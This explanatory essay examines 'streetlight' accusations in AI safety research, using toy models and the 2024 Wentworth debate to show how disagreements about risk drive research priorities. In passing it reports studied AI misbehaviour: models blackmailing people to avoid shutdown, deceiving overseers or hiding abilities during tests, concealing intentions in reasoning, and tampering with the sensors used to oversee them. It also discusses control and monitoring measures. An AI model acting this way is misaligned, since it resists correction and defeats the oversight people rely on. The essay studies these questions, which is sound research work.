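# Streetlight accusations in AI safety research and the disagreements about risk behind them

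## What does a streetlight accusation claim?

A streetlight accusation is the charge that researchers work on a problem because it is easy to study, although the important problem is a different one. Scientists in many fields have accused their colleagues of this. In AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, the charge became prominent with John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024).

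The name comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man admits that he dropped them in the park but says he is looking here because the light is better. In *Joke* (2013), a message to a mailing list on American dialects, Garson O'Toole reported the earliest printing he knew of, in the Boston Herald of May 24, 1924. The lost object in that version is a two-dollar bill. In an undated Persian version, Nasreddin, a character in Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room of his house and looks for it in the yard.

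In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioral sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan turned the joke into a criticism of researchers. He called the error "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much of the work in those sciences. Noam Chomsky later drew nearly the opposite moral from the story, which was that scientists look where the light is because they have no other choice.

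Applied to a field of research, the charge bundles four claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. Area A receives a large share of the effort.
2. Area B matters more at the margin: the next unit of effort would reduce more risk in B than in A.
3. A's ease of study explains why so many people work on it.
4. Ease is not a good enough reason in this case.

All four claims are easy to accept in the joke, because the policeman can see where the man is searching, and the man himself says that the keys are in the park and that he chose the spot for its light. Researchers rarely admit anything like this. Someone who studies A will normally say that A matters, or that work on A will help with B later. The accuser then has to argue for each claim separately, using different evidence for each.

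### Counting the effort

The effort an area receives can be measured by counting papers, people or money. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 72% of them in three subdomains. Interpretability, which examines the inner workings of models, had 34.9%. Red-teaming, which attacks models to expose their failures, had 19.3%, and alignment training, which adjusts models to behave as intended, had 18.2%. Of all the papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in actual use.

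Published work does cluster around things a computer can score. But the number of papers is only a rough proxy for effort, since a paper that took a student a summer counts as much as one that took a company team a year. Counting papers also can't show whether 72% is too much, because researchers may concentrate on these topics for their importance rather than because they are easy to score.

### Comparing what the effort buys

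To say that B matters more than A, an accuser needs a threat model, which is an account of how AI would cause harm. It covers which systems would cause the harm, by what route, how likely it is and how soon it would happen. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. "Threat model" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity, where it implies an attacker. Some AI risks involve no clear attacker, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers "risk modeling".

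The other terms are easier to see in a house. Suppose an owner worries about water damage and has a few free weekends to prevent it. Her threat model is that water will come in through the roof or from the old pipes inside the walls, probably within ten years. *Importance* is how much of the total risk an area's problem accounts for, and she puts 20% of the risk in the roof and 80% in the pipes. *Tractability* is how much an extra unit of effort reduces the risk in an area. A weekend on the roof would remove a quarter of the roof's risk. A weekend on the pipes, which she cannot see, would remove a twentieth of theirs. Multiplying the two figures gives the value of her next weekend:

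- Roof: 20% × 1/4 = 5% of the total risk
- Pipes: 80% × 1/20 = 4% of the total risk

She should start with the roof, although the pipes are four times as dangerous. But after one weekend the obvious holes are fixed, and a second weekend on the roof might remove only a twentieth of the remaining roof risk, which is less than 1% of the original total risk. The pipes are now the better choice. If she keeps working on the roof because she can count the tiles she has replaced, she shows *measurability bias*, which means giving an area more effort than she thinks its importance and tractability justify because its results are easy to measure.

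Her neighbor thinks that 95% of the risk lies in the pipes. By his figures, even her first weekend on the roof was a mistake, because it removed 1.25% of the risk and a weekend on the pipes would have removed 4.75%. But he would be wrong to call her biased, since they disagree about how much of the risk lies in the pipes.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, uses much the same arithmetic. It multiplies three factors: scale (how much good solving the whole problem would do), solvability (what fraction of it would be solved by doubling the resources) and neglectedness (how few resources it has now). Tractability, as defined above, combines the last two. Ageing, for example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes work on preventing it, but it may still be a poor choice because many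 scientists believe it is very hard to solve.

Some of the framework's cautions apply directly to streetlight accusations. Neglect counts in a problem's favor only if other people neglect it for bad reasons, so an accuser cannot argue for B merely by pointing out that few people work on it. The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it, and an accuser could likewise compare a narrow, promising B with a broad, uneven A. 80,000 Hours adds that solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast. For problems that would arise only with future AI systems, scale has to be forecast too.

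A streetlight accusation presupposes a threat model, because a problem's importance is its share of the total risk, and no one can estimate that total without first saying what could go wrong. *Whose Safety?* and Wentworth both criticize the priorities of AI safety research, but they disagree about which important work is missing. *Whose Safety?* calls for studies of people and institutions, the kind of research that has documented harm to Black communities, while Wentworth is concerned with bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

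Some researchers have tried to write down the threat models first. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, part of the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed existing threat models for existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects) in order to choose research projects better. Shah argued that such models are important but conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples. If an accuser doesn't give a threat model, listeners will not all assume the same one.

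### Showing that ease is the cause

Even if A gets most of the effort and B matters more, ease might not be the reason. Researchers could have misjudged the risk, or followed a funder who did. Showing that ease is the cause would require comparing many problems that differ in both ease and importance to see which of the two predicts effort. Genetics comes close to allowing this comparison, because biologists can list every human gene.

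Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of genes to predict how many papers had been published on each gene. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen features accounted for nearly all of the predictive power, including the length of the gene and the abundance of its products in various tissues. Biologists had suspected that all fifteen affect how well traditional methods can study a gene. A similar model predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43.

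This is strong evidence that something besides known medical importance steers the effort, but weaker evidence that ease does. Several of the fifteen features measure how well people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene, and Stoeger and colleagues elsewhere treat sensitivity to mutations as a sign that a gene is important. A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined which genes scientists mention in a paper's title or abstract after a genome-wide experiment has flagged them. Practical convenience is easier to see in this narrower decision. Of 45 factors, 33 were associated with the choice in at least one type of experiment. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a suitable plasmid, a loop of DNA that laboratories use as a tool, was available.

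*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies causation. It treats the light as earlier data about one option, which can mislead a group even when every member is rational. In a small example of this, five players choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. Everyone sees the first-round results, and players who pick the same project each get its full value.

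With no advance information, the players spread out. Each earns 3 on average in the first round, and in the second they all move to the best project found, which is worth about 8 on average, for a total of 11. If everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 5, each player can earn 10 by taking it twice. A player who explores alone can expect 3 in the first round and 6 in the second, for a total of 9, so nobody explores. Each player ends up with 10 instead of 11, and the group's chance of finding a project worth 10 drops from two in three to zero.

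When Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a game of this kind with real players, revealing a middling project cut the group's payoff by 5% and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. They then studied 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely where early research had found a promising but second-best gene than where the early finds had all been poor. The effect held up when they used the overlap between human and mouse genes to check that the early finds caused the difference. A gene that mice share is cheaper to study and tends to get attention first, and whether such genes are the valuable ones for a given disease is close to chance.

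Researchers do crowd around problems that are easier to study, and this can cause a field to miss discoveries. But crowding can happen even when every researcher has chosen sensibly, so it doesn't prove that any of them is biased.

Showing that individuals are biased requires some measure of what they themselves care about. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) found that people who saw a single charity offered more money if its administrative costs were low, regardless of how many lives it saved per dollar. The pattern changed when people could compare two charities side by side. They call this evaluability bias, the tendency to give an attribute weight according to how easy it is to evaluate. Measurability bias is the same tendency in choosing what to research. It is much harder to demonstrate there, because nobody can compare two research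 areas by how many lives each saves.

### When ease is a good reason

Ease of study often makes a problem more tractable, and when it does, it is a reason to work on that problem. The drunk is making a mistake only if he knows where his keys are. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short post on the blog The Universe of Disco, distinguishes him from someone who doesn't know where their wallet fell. Trying the lamppost first is a good strategy for that person, provided they are prepared to move on to the dark alley later.

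Starting under the lamp can save a lot of time. If a full search takes five minutes under the lamp and an hour in the alley, and the wallet is equally likely to be in either place, starting under the lamp takes 35 minutes on average, compared with more than 62 for starting in the alley. The lamp remains the better first choice until the chance that the wallet is there falls below one in thirteen. A researcher who thinks an easy area probably isn't where the danger lies can therefore still be right to look there first. It would be hard to defend staying there after the search has found nothing.

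Even if B comes out ahead in a comparison that counts tractability, and so already includes this advantage, there can still be a case for working on A, because that work can produce tools for B or reveal where the risk lies. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, relies on an argument of this sort. It argues that rapid progress is hard without close contact with the thing being studied, and that people who reason without that contact can focus on problems that never arise or miss large ones that do. This argument suits Anthropic, whose business is building the models in question, and that is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it.

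A researcher with a gift for A may also do more good there, even if the average newcomer should choose B. 80,000 Hours notes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. To answer reasons like these, an accuser needs evidence about whether past results from A have helped anyone working on B, and whether people leave A once the easy gains are gone.

### Optimists and pessimists

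Much of the disagreement over streetlight accusations in AI safety is about which problems pose most of the risk. From here on, an *optimist* is someone who thinks they are problems that current methods can measure and reduce, and a *pessimist* is someone who thinks they are problems that current methods cannot yet measure.

"Optimist" and "pessimist" here describe beliefs about how much of the danger researchers can already test for, not temperament. An optimist may believe that AI is extremely dangerous, and worry about it, but think researchers can already test for that kind of danger. A pessimist may put the total risk quite low and still think that nearly all of it is of kinds they can't yet test for.

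Anthropic uses "optimistic" and "pessimistic" for a different scale, how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are extensions of today's, such as deliberate misuse, along with the effects of automation and shifts in international power. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can avert it. In its pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Someone who is pessimistic about measurement could still expect researchers to solve the problem once they find a way to study it.

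Each view of the risk calls for different work. Anthropic might shift effort toward helping policymakers with AI's effects on society if the optimistic scenarios hold, but in the pessimistic ones its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and to warn people. Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. An optimist takes good test results on present models as a sign that the methods work, but a pessimist expected the same results and has no reason to change their mind.

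## How can one division of effort look right to an optimist and wrong to a pessimist?

The house owner and her neighbor disagreed about how to spend one weekend, but a research field has years of work to divide. A small model shows how much two careful people can disagree about dividing that work when they differ only about where the risk lies.

### A field with 100 units of effort

The numbers here are invented for illustration. A field has 100 units of effort to divide between area M, where results are easy to measure, and area H, where they are hard to measure. If M gets x_M units and H gets x_H, the work removes this share of the total risk:

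p_M × (1 − exp(−0.04 x_M)) + p_H × (1 − exp(−0.01 x_H))

Here p_M and p_H stand for the importance of the two areas. Each unit of effort spent on M removes about 4% of the remaining risk in M, and each unit spent on H removes about 1% of the remaining risk in H. The optimist puts 80% of the risk in M and 20% in H, and the pessimist does the reverse. They agree about everything else.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) used the same kind of curve to ask how a scientific community should divide its workers between two methods of solving one problem. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumed that all the scientists had the same goal and assessed the methods in the same way. The optimist and the pessimist assess the methods differently, so each has to work out the best split separately.

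The best split depends on the marginal return in each area, which is the risk that one more unit would remove:

- M: 0.04 × p_M × exp(−0.04 x_M)
- H: 0.01 × p_H × exp(−0.01 x_H)

If one return is higher, moving a unit to that area removes more risk. At the best split the two returns are therefore equal, unless one area deserves everything. Setting them equal, replacing x_H with 100 − x_M and taking logarithms gives

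ln(4 p_M / p_H) = 0.05 x_M − 1, so x_M = 20 + 20 × ln(4 p_M / p_H)

For the pessimist, the ratio 4 × 0.2 / 0.8 is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so M gets 20 units and H gets 80. For the optimist, the ratio is 16 and its logarithm is about 2.77, so M gets 75.5 units and H gets 24.5.

Assigning each unit of effort to the area where it would remove the most risk next gives the same answer. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes this procedure for searches. By the optimist's figures, a first unit removes about 3.2% of the total risk if it goes to M and 0.2% if it goes to H, so she puts her first 69 units into M. By then, another unit in M would also remove only 0.2%, and from there she gives H four units for every one she gives M. By the pessimist's figures, a first unit removes 0.8% in either area, so he follows the four-to-one rule from the beginning.

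| Split (M / H) | Risk removed, by the optimist's account | Risk removed, by the pessimist's account |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5 / 24.5 | 80% | 36% |
| 20 / 80 | 55% | 55% |

The pessimist looks at the optimist's split and sees a field that has thrown away a third of the safety it could have had. The optimist would object to his split at least as strongly, since by her account it removes 55% of the risk when 80% was available. (His split scores the same on both accounts because it removes 55% of the risk in each area.)

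The optimist and the pessimist apply the same formula correctly to different beliefs about the world, and at least one of them has false beliefs. Search theory, which the US Navy developed to find submarines in the Second World War, distinguishes correct reasoning from accurate beliefs. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, compares the chance of finding a target according to the searcher's beliefs with the true chance, which depends on where the target is. The plan that is best according to the searcher's beliefs can have a lower true chance of success than another plan. No method can guarantee the plan with the best true chance, because that plan puts all the effort where the target is, which the searcher would have to know already.

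The exact figures deserve little weight, because *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of a research project at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that slightly weakening two assumptions in Kitcher's model and a related model changes their behavior qualitatively. But one example is enough to show that someone can honestly believe a lopsided split is best, so the split alone does not reveal the motive behind it.

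In real disputes, people also disagree about things that the optimist and the pessimist took for granted.

### How likely each harm is

Someone who expects AI systems to pursue goals of their own will want research on alignment, or getting systems to pursue the goals people intend. If someone instead expects criminals or governments to misuse obedient systems, they will worry about what an aligned system would do for those users, and may prefer research on making models resist manipulation. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) think both dangers are severe and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

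Priorities also depend on who seems likely to cause the harm. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who did the underlying research at OpenAI, used the example of biological weapons. Publishing powerful models for anyone to download looks reckless if the worry is terrorists, but it might help defenders if the worry is states, which will have such models anyway. Ngo also pointed out that different fears often call for the same technical work. For example, monitoring AI for misbehavior requires much of the same machinery as monitoring users for it.

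These are factual disagreements, although the events in question may be ones that nobody has yet observed.

### How hard the problem is

Two alignment researchers at Anthropic, writing within a few months of each other, agreed that the company's models were behaving fairly well but disagreed about what that meant. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike relied on automated audits, in which one AI tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, models had improved greatly in six months. Fairly simple additions to their training had almost eliminated one family of misbehavior, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike expects to keep making such improvements until an AI can do alignment research as well as people, and then to give it the harder problem of aligning systems that people no longer understand.

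Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), called this a very good plan but thought people still had to work on the hard parts themselves. One hard part is overseeing a system whose work is too complex for people to check. Another is training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, where gaining money and influence helps a system score well. Hubinger thought the field had hardly encountered either problem. The corresponding choice is whether to prioritize refining the audits and fixes for present models or deliberately building models with kinds of faults that present models do not yet show. Both researchers want some of each, but they disagree about how reassuring the success so far should be.

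Others read the same period less favorably. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that models have become more aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes even that improvement, and attributes misalignment to the way training grades tasks that are hard to check. Audits would also have the most trouble detecting faults on those tasks.

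These are all factual disagreements about tractability, and believing that a problem is harder can either raise or lower the effort it should get. Suppose someone believes that half the risk is in each area. In the model, H should get 50 units if it is as easy as M, 55 if it is half as easy, and 8 if it is forty times harder. A moderately hard problem needs more effort, but effort on an extremely hard one achieves so little that it is better spent elsewhere. If the pessimist came to believe that H was ten times harder than he had thought, he would move 39 units out of it and give M a majority, even though he still believed that 80% of the risk was in H.

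### How much time remains

Less time means less total effort to divide. With 50 units, the optimist would put everything into M. With 400, she would put about 135 into M and about 265 into H, with the same view of the risk. She starts with M in every case and works on H only if there is enough time.

The model leaves out how long research takes to become useful, and adding this delay sharpens the disagreement. A mathematical theory of how goal-directed agents behave might take decades to become useful, whereas a finding about how today's language models work internally could be useful this year. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has an obvious reason to study the language models, while someone who expects it in thirty years has time to develop the theory. Vladimir Nesov argued against this inference in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He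 reasoned that if AI systems will soon do research themselves, even a hopelessly incomplete theory could help direct their work, and without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment.

According to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, a planner needs to consider both the probability of each timeline and the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline comes true. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each timeline is and still disagree about which ones to plan for. Time can also make some disagreements harmless. Hong proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a searcher with unlimited effort will eventually find the target despite mistaken beliefs, provided those beliefs did not rule out its true location.

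### Whether partial solutions help

So far, every unit of effort has removed some risk. Kitcher also considered returns that grow slowly until an approach has a critical mass of workers, then rise steeply and level off. In an extreme version, H yields nothing until it has 90 units, at which point all of its risk disappears. The optimist should then put everything into M, because her 24.5 units in H would achieve nothing. The pessimist should put 90 units into H. A compromise that gave H 50 units would remove none of its risk.

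People who think risk falls steadily with effort have reason to work on *AI control*, which aims to make it hard for a misaligned system to do damage even if nobody has fixed the misalignment. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Greenblatt thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. People who think a sufficiently capable system will defeat any imperfect safeguard would prefer to work on a training method they could trust before using it, even if they couldn't check the result. Hubinger, who also supports control, calls this "one-shotting" alignment.

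Much depends on the factual question of whether safeguards fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If they share a weakness, all three could fail together as often as one time in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment methods fail together. A commenter on Leike's post saw the same danger in automated research, because automated researchers built from one model would tend to make the same mistakes and miss them in each other's work.

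Complete success in one area may also leave some of the risk in place. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), an aligned system can still cause harm through its interactions with other systems and with institutions. Someone persuaded by this would study groups of AI systems and the organizations that use them, even if that meant doing less to improve the training of single models.

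### Which harms count

An area's share of the risk depends on how likely and how severe its harms are, and severity is partly a moral judgment. Suppose two people agree that the harms in M will kill 20 million people if nobody works on them, and that H carries a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. In expected deaths, H accounts for 80 million out of 100 million, which gives the pessimist's shares. The second person also counts the people who would never be born, and puts the loss from extinction at 80 billion lives. H's share then rises to about 98%, and the best split gives it all 100 units. Although the two agree on every fact, the first would still fund research on, say, dangerous errors in medical AI, while the second would fund only research on preventing extinction.

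Moral views also affect how much it is worth to prevent a takeover by AI. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* calculates that value by multiplying the reduction in the probability of a takeover by how good the future would be without one. Someone who predicts that a handful of people would rule that future, and judges on moral grounds that such rule would be terrible, would put a low value on preventing a takeover. They might prefer research on how to stop AI from concentrating power.

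### When progress for one side is a setback for the other

The model also assumes that work in one area never makes the other more dangerous. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that it can. They identify three ideals that the word "alignment" can refer to. *Task Reliability* means that an AI does what people want it to do. *Social Judiciousness* means that its outputs, in the settings where people use it, do not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. *Takeover Avoidance* means that it does not steer the world toward outcomes people would reject.

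Jha and colleagues' clearest example is hallucination, when language models make things up. A researcher worried about misinformation will want models to hallucinate less. A researcher worried about takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, could be better at deceiving its overseers or hiding its abilities during a test. Jha and colleagues trace the conflict to two classes of threat model. In one, AI causes harm because it is bad at something, and in the other, because it is very good at something and uses that ability for the wrong ends. Making AI more competent reduces the first kind of harm but can increase the second.

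Given the optimist's and pessimist's shares, one project could earn both praise and blame. Suppose it cuts the risk in M by 5% and raises the risk in H by 2%. The total risk then falls by 3.6% under the optimist's shares and rises by 0.6% under the pessimist's. The pessimist thinks the work does harm, which is a more serious objection than a streetlight accusation.

A second conflict arises when developers train a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable. Users may be happier with the result, but the training can teach the model to conceal its intentions. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as removing harmful material from training data, serves several ideals at once. Their examples show that the ideals can conflict, but they have not measured how often this happens. They also leave it to future experiments to test whether reducing hallucination makes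 models measurably better at deception.

Researchers can prefer different ideals for factual or moral reasons. Someone who finds an AI takeover quite plausible could still work on something else because the problem looks hopeless, which is a factual judgment, or because they feel a stronger duty to people whom AI is harming now, which is a moral one. These possibilities weaken Jha and colleagues' argument that the disagreement cannot be purely moral. They reason that almost nobody wants a takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must think one implausible, which is a belief about facts. The hallucination dispute does look mostly factual, since it depends on how likely a takeover is and on whether greater accuracy makes one more likely.

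### All harms, or only catastrophes?

When people disagree this much about priorities, the definition of the field matters because it influences whose work gets funding and whom governments consult. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare several definitions. Under the Safety Conception, AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini document the Catastrophic Conception in the mission statements and writings of people in the field, but they argue for the Safety Conception.

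Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two research communities, each organized on a different principle. In the first, projects compete on how much harm they can be expected to prevent. In the second, projects aimed at present or smaller harms lose automatically, however much good they would do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second principle to backfire even against catastrophes, because large and small harms often have the same source. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. They also note that researchers can carry out and assess technical work much more easily on existing systems. They see this as a reason to keep such work in the field, while a streetlight accuser sees it as a temptation.

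The two-area model supports part of their case. If the field excluded the harms in M and gave all 100 units to H, it would remove 51% of the risk instead of 55% by the pessimist's account, and 13% instead of 80% by the optimist's. Excluding M would therefore remove slightly less risk even if the pessimist is right, and far less if the optimist is right.

But opening the field to all harms doesn't settle how to divide its effort. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer by saying that this work would keep its priority if it had more merit as harm reduction, though they suspect it doesn't. The pessimist suspects it does, so he could accept the Safety Conception in full and still ask for 80 units for H. This part of the disagreement is factual, because it concerns which projects would prevent the most harm.

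The Safety Conception leaves open moral questions about how to weigh different harms. To rank projects by merit, someone has to decide how many wrongful arrests are as bad as a small chance of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that some worthwhile AI research is not about reducing harm. If a bank's AI refuses someone a loan, research on *algorithmic recourse* can help that person understand the decision and perhaps challenge it. Interpretability research might study the same AI to predict and correct its mistakes. A funder who thinks people are owed an explanation, whether or not it prevents future harm, has a reason to fund the recourse work regardless of how they estimate the risks.

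## Was the 2024 dispute over alignment research about bias or about risk?

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on mathematical theory, posted *The Field of AI Alignment* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field discuss their work. He had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared problems and methods and then make much faster progress, but he had nearly lost that hope. He thought the field had begun to settle on problems that are easy to work on, and that most researchers were neglecting the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

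In the comments on the essay, Wentworth applied the charge to *prosaic alignment*, which tries to make AI systems safe by studying and adjusting current kinds of models. He thought people doing this work were making no progress on the hard problems, even indirectly. In many of the replies, people defended prosaic work, and in a few they argued that theorists like Wentworth were the ones wasting their effort.

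### A premise that Wentworth did not defend

Wentworth told readers he would mostly take the charge as given, and he referred them to two earlier pieces for the argument itself. He expected most of the field to reject the charge, and he thought answering all their reasons would take hundreds of pages that nobody would ever write. He also apologized to the researchers he was criticizing, admitting that he was treating them like children told to be quiet while the grownups talked.

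In his series of posts *Why Not Just…*, Wentworth explains why he expects apparently simple plans for alignment to fail. One plan is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Wentworth objects that people who don't understand the problem won't know what work to ask for, or whether the work they get back is any good. Another plan is to build systems, see what goes wrong and fix it, as engineers usually do. Wentworth replies that this only works for faults that people notice in time, and he expects them not to notice the most dangerous faults in time.

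The other was a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to work on alignment. Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to carry over to a very wide range of new tasks, while the good behavior trained into it will not. He goes through other researchers' plans and argues that most don't address this problem.

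Both pieces rest on a pessimist's threat model, in which the worst faults stay hidden until a system is very capable, so tests on today's models miss most of the risk. Readers who doubt this have little reason to accept Wentworth's premise. The rest of his essay gives them no further reason, because it explains why researchers would choose easy problems, whether or not those are the wrong ones. Wentworth acknowledged that his main explanation was compatible with the easy problems being the right ones to work on.

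### Why researchers would drift toward easy work

Wentworth's main explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps going. Funders keep paying him because they can see his results but can't easily see whether those results make humanity safer.

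An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy area and a hard one. Each year, 80% of the people in the easy area and 20% of those in the hard area get results, and everyone else leaves. After two years, 32 people remain in the easy area and 2 in the hard one. The easy area now has 94% of the researchers, although nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more.

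Wentworth thought selection was only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also seemed to avoid hard problems. His example is Carol, who is also working on ELK. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case, people would never notice, so they could neither fix the problem nor train the system to avoid it. Carol wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on the sensors at all, but she sees no way to start and turns back to something easier within seconds.

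Carol finds a justification only afterward. She might add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it, or say that an easier version is still useful or will help make near-term AI safe enough to solve the harder one. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether her work is useful, because the people around her treat it as useful. As evidence he mentioned a workshop in which participants tried to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move, and apparently added false simplifying assumptions very reliably. However, the game's designers made sure each level has a solution, while Carol's problem may not have one, so she may have a better reason to give up.

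Wentworth also described how an AI company might choose its view of the risk. An executive, Sam, wants to win the race to build very powerful AI but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. (Readers would have recognized Sam Altman of OpenAI and the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.) Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view can, with some effort, be used to justify racing in some circumstances. Sam makes Paul's view the company's official view, and the version that spreads through the company is even more convenient.

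Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of the problem. He believed that most newcomers came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He thought typical science and engineering students lacked the skills to find an approach to the hard problems. He wanted to recruit people about as technically able as a physicist with a doctorate, and have them form a community largely separate from the existing field. He had met such people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

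### Does the neglected work matter more?

Several of the strongest replies attacked the idea that another unit of effort would reduce more risk if it went to the hard problems.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, objected to the example of Alice and Bob. Wentworth had made Alice right to see no way forward and Bob wrong to think he had found one. Kidd thought this was far too confident about both ELK and debate. The objections to them are mostly about the worst case, and nobody has proved that either approach is impossible. A patchwork of imperfect methods might still work. Kidd said he would give up on these approaches if he were confident that theory ruled out such a patchwork. He also suspected that people often decide trial and error has failed when they have only reached the first obstacle.

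If Kidd is right, Alice may have quit too early and Bob may have been right to continue. The example therefore illustrates selection but is not evidence that selection is steering people away from the important work. Kidd and Wentworth's dispute is about tractability, specifically how hard ELK and debate are and whether partial solutions would help.

Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, was sympathetic to the view that most prosaic alignment is streetlighting but denied that this discredited the field. He compared it with research on making AI more capable. For years, some specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that missed the essence of intelligence. Their criticisms were partly right, but the networks proved to be real progress toward general intelligence. Gao also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a major machine-learning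 conference were useless for achieving general intelligence, yet the field had advanced alarmingly fast.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the most popular work was bad too. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in capabilities research as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that first set out how language models improve as they grow.

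Gao's analogy shows that a field can progress even when much of its work is useless, but it depends on researchers being able to tell which work is good. When someone builds a more capable AI, other researchers can see that it works and copy the method, so good ideas eventually spread even if few people liked them at first. If the pessimists are right, a method for aligning very powerful systems could look successful until it fails, and the field would have no comparable way to identify the good 10%.

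The two also tried to name the research they disagreed about. Wentworth proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the problem, with all the unpredictable changes that would bring. Apart from interpretability, which Wentworth largely exempted from the charge, Gao listed four kinds of work that he thought might qualify:

- building models with deliberate faults, to learn what it takes for such faults to arise
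- finding out why neural networks sometimes behave well in new situations and sometimes do not
- making the systems that score an AI's behavior harder to fool
- helping people oversee AI systems whose work is difficult to check

Wentworth thought that all four, as practiced, were basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than humans. He later made an exception for one mathematical approach to how networks learn, and he acknowledged that frightening demonstrations could help the political case for safety. Gao had already agreed that much of the field's work was streetlighting, so his dispute with Wentworth was about which research would help.

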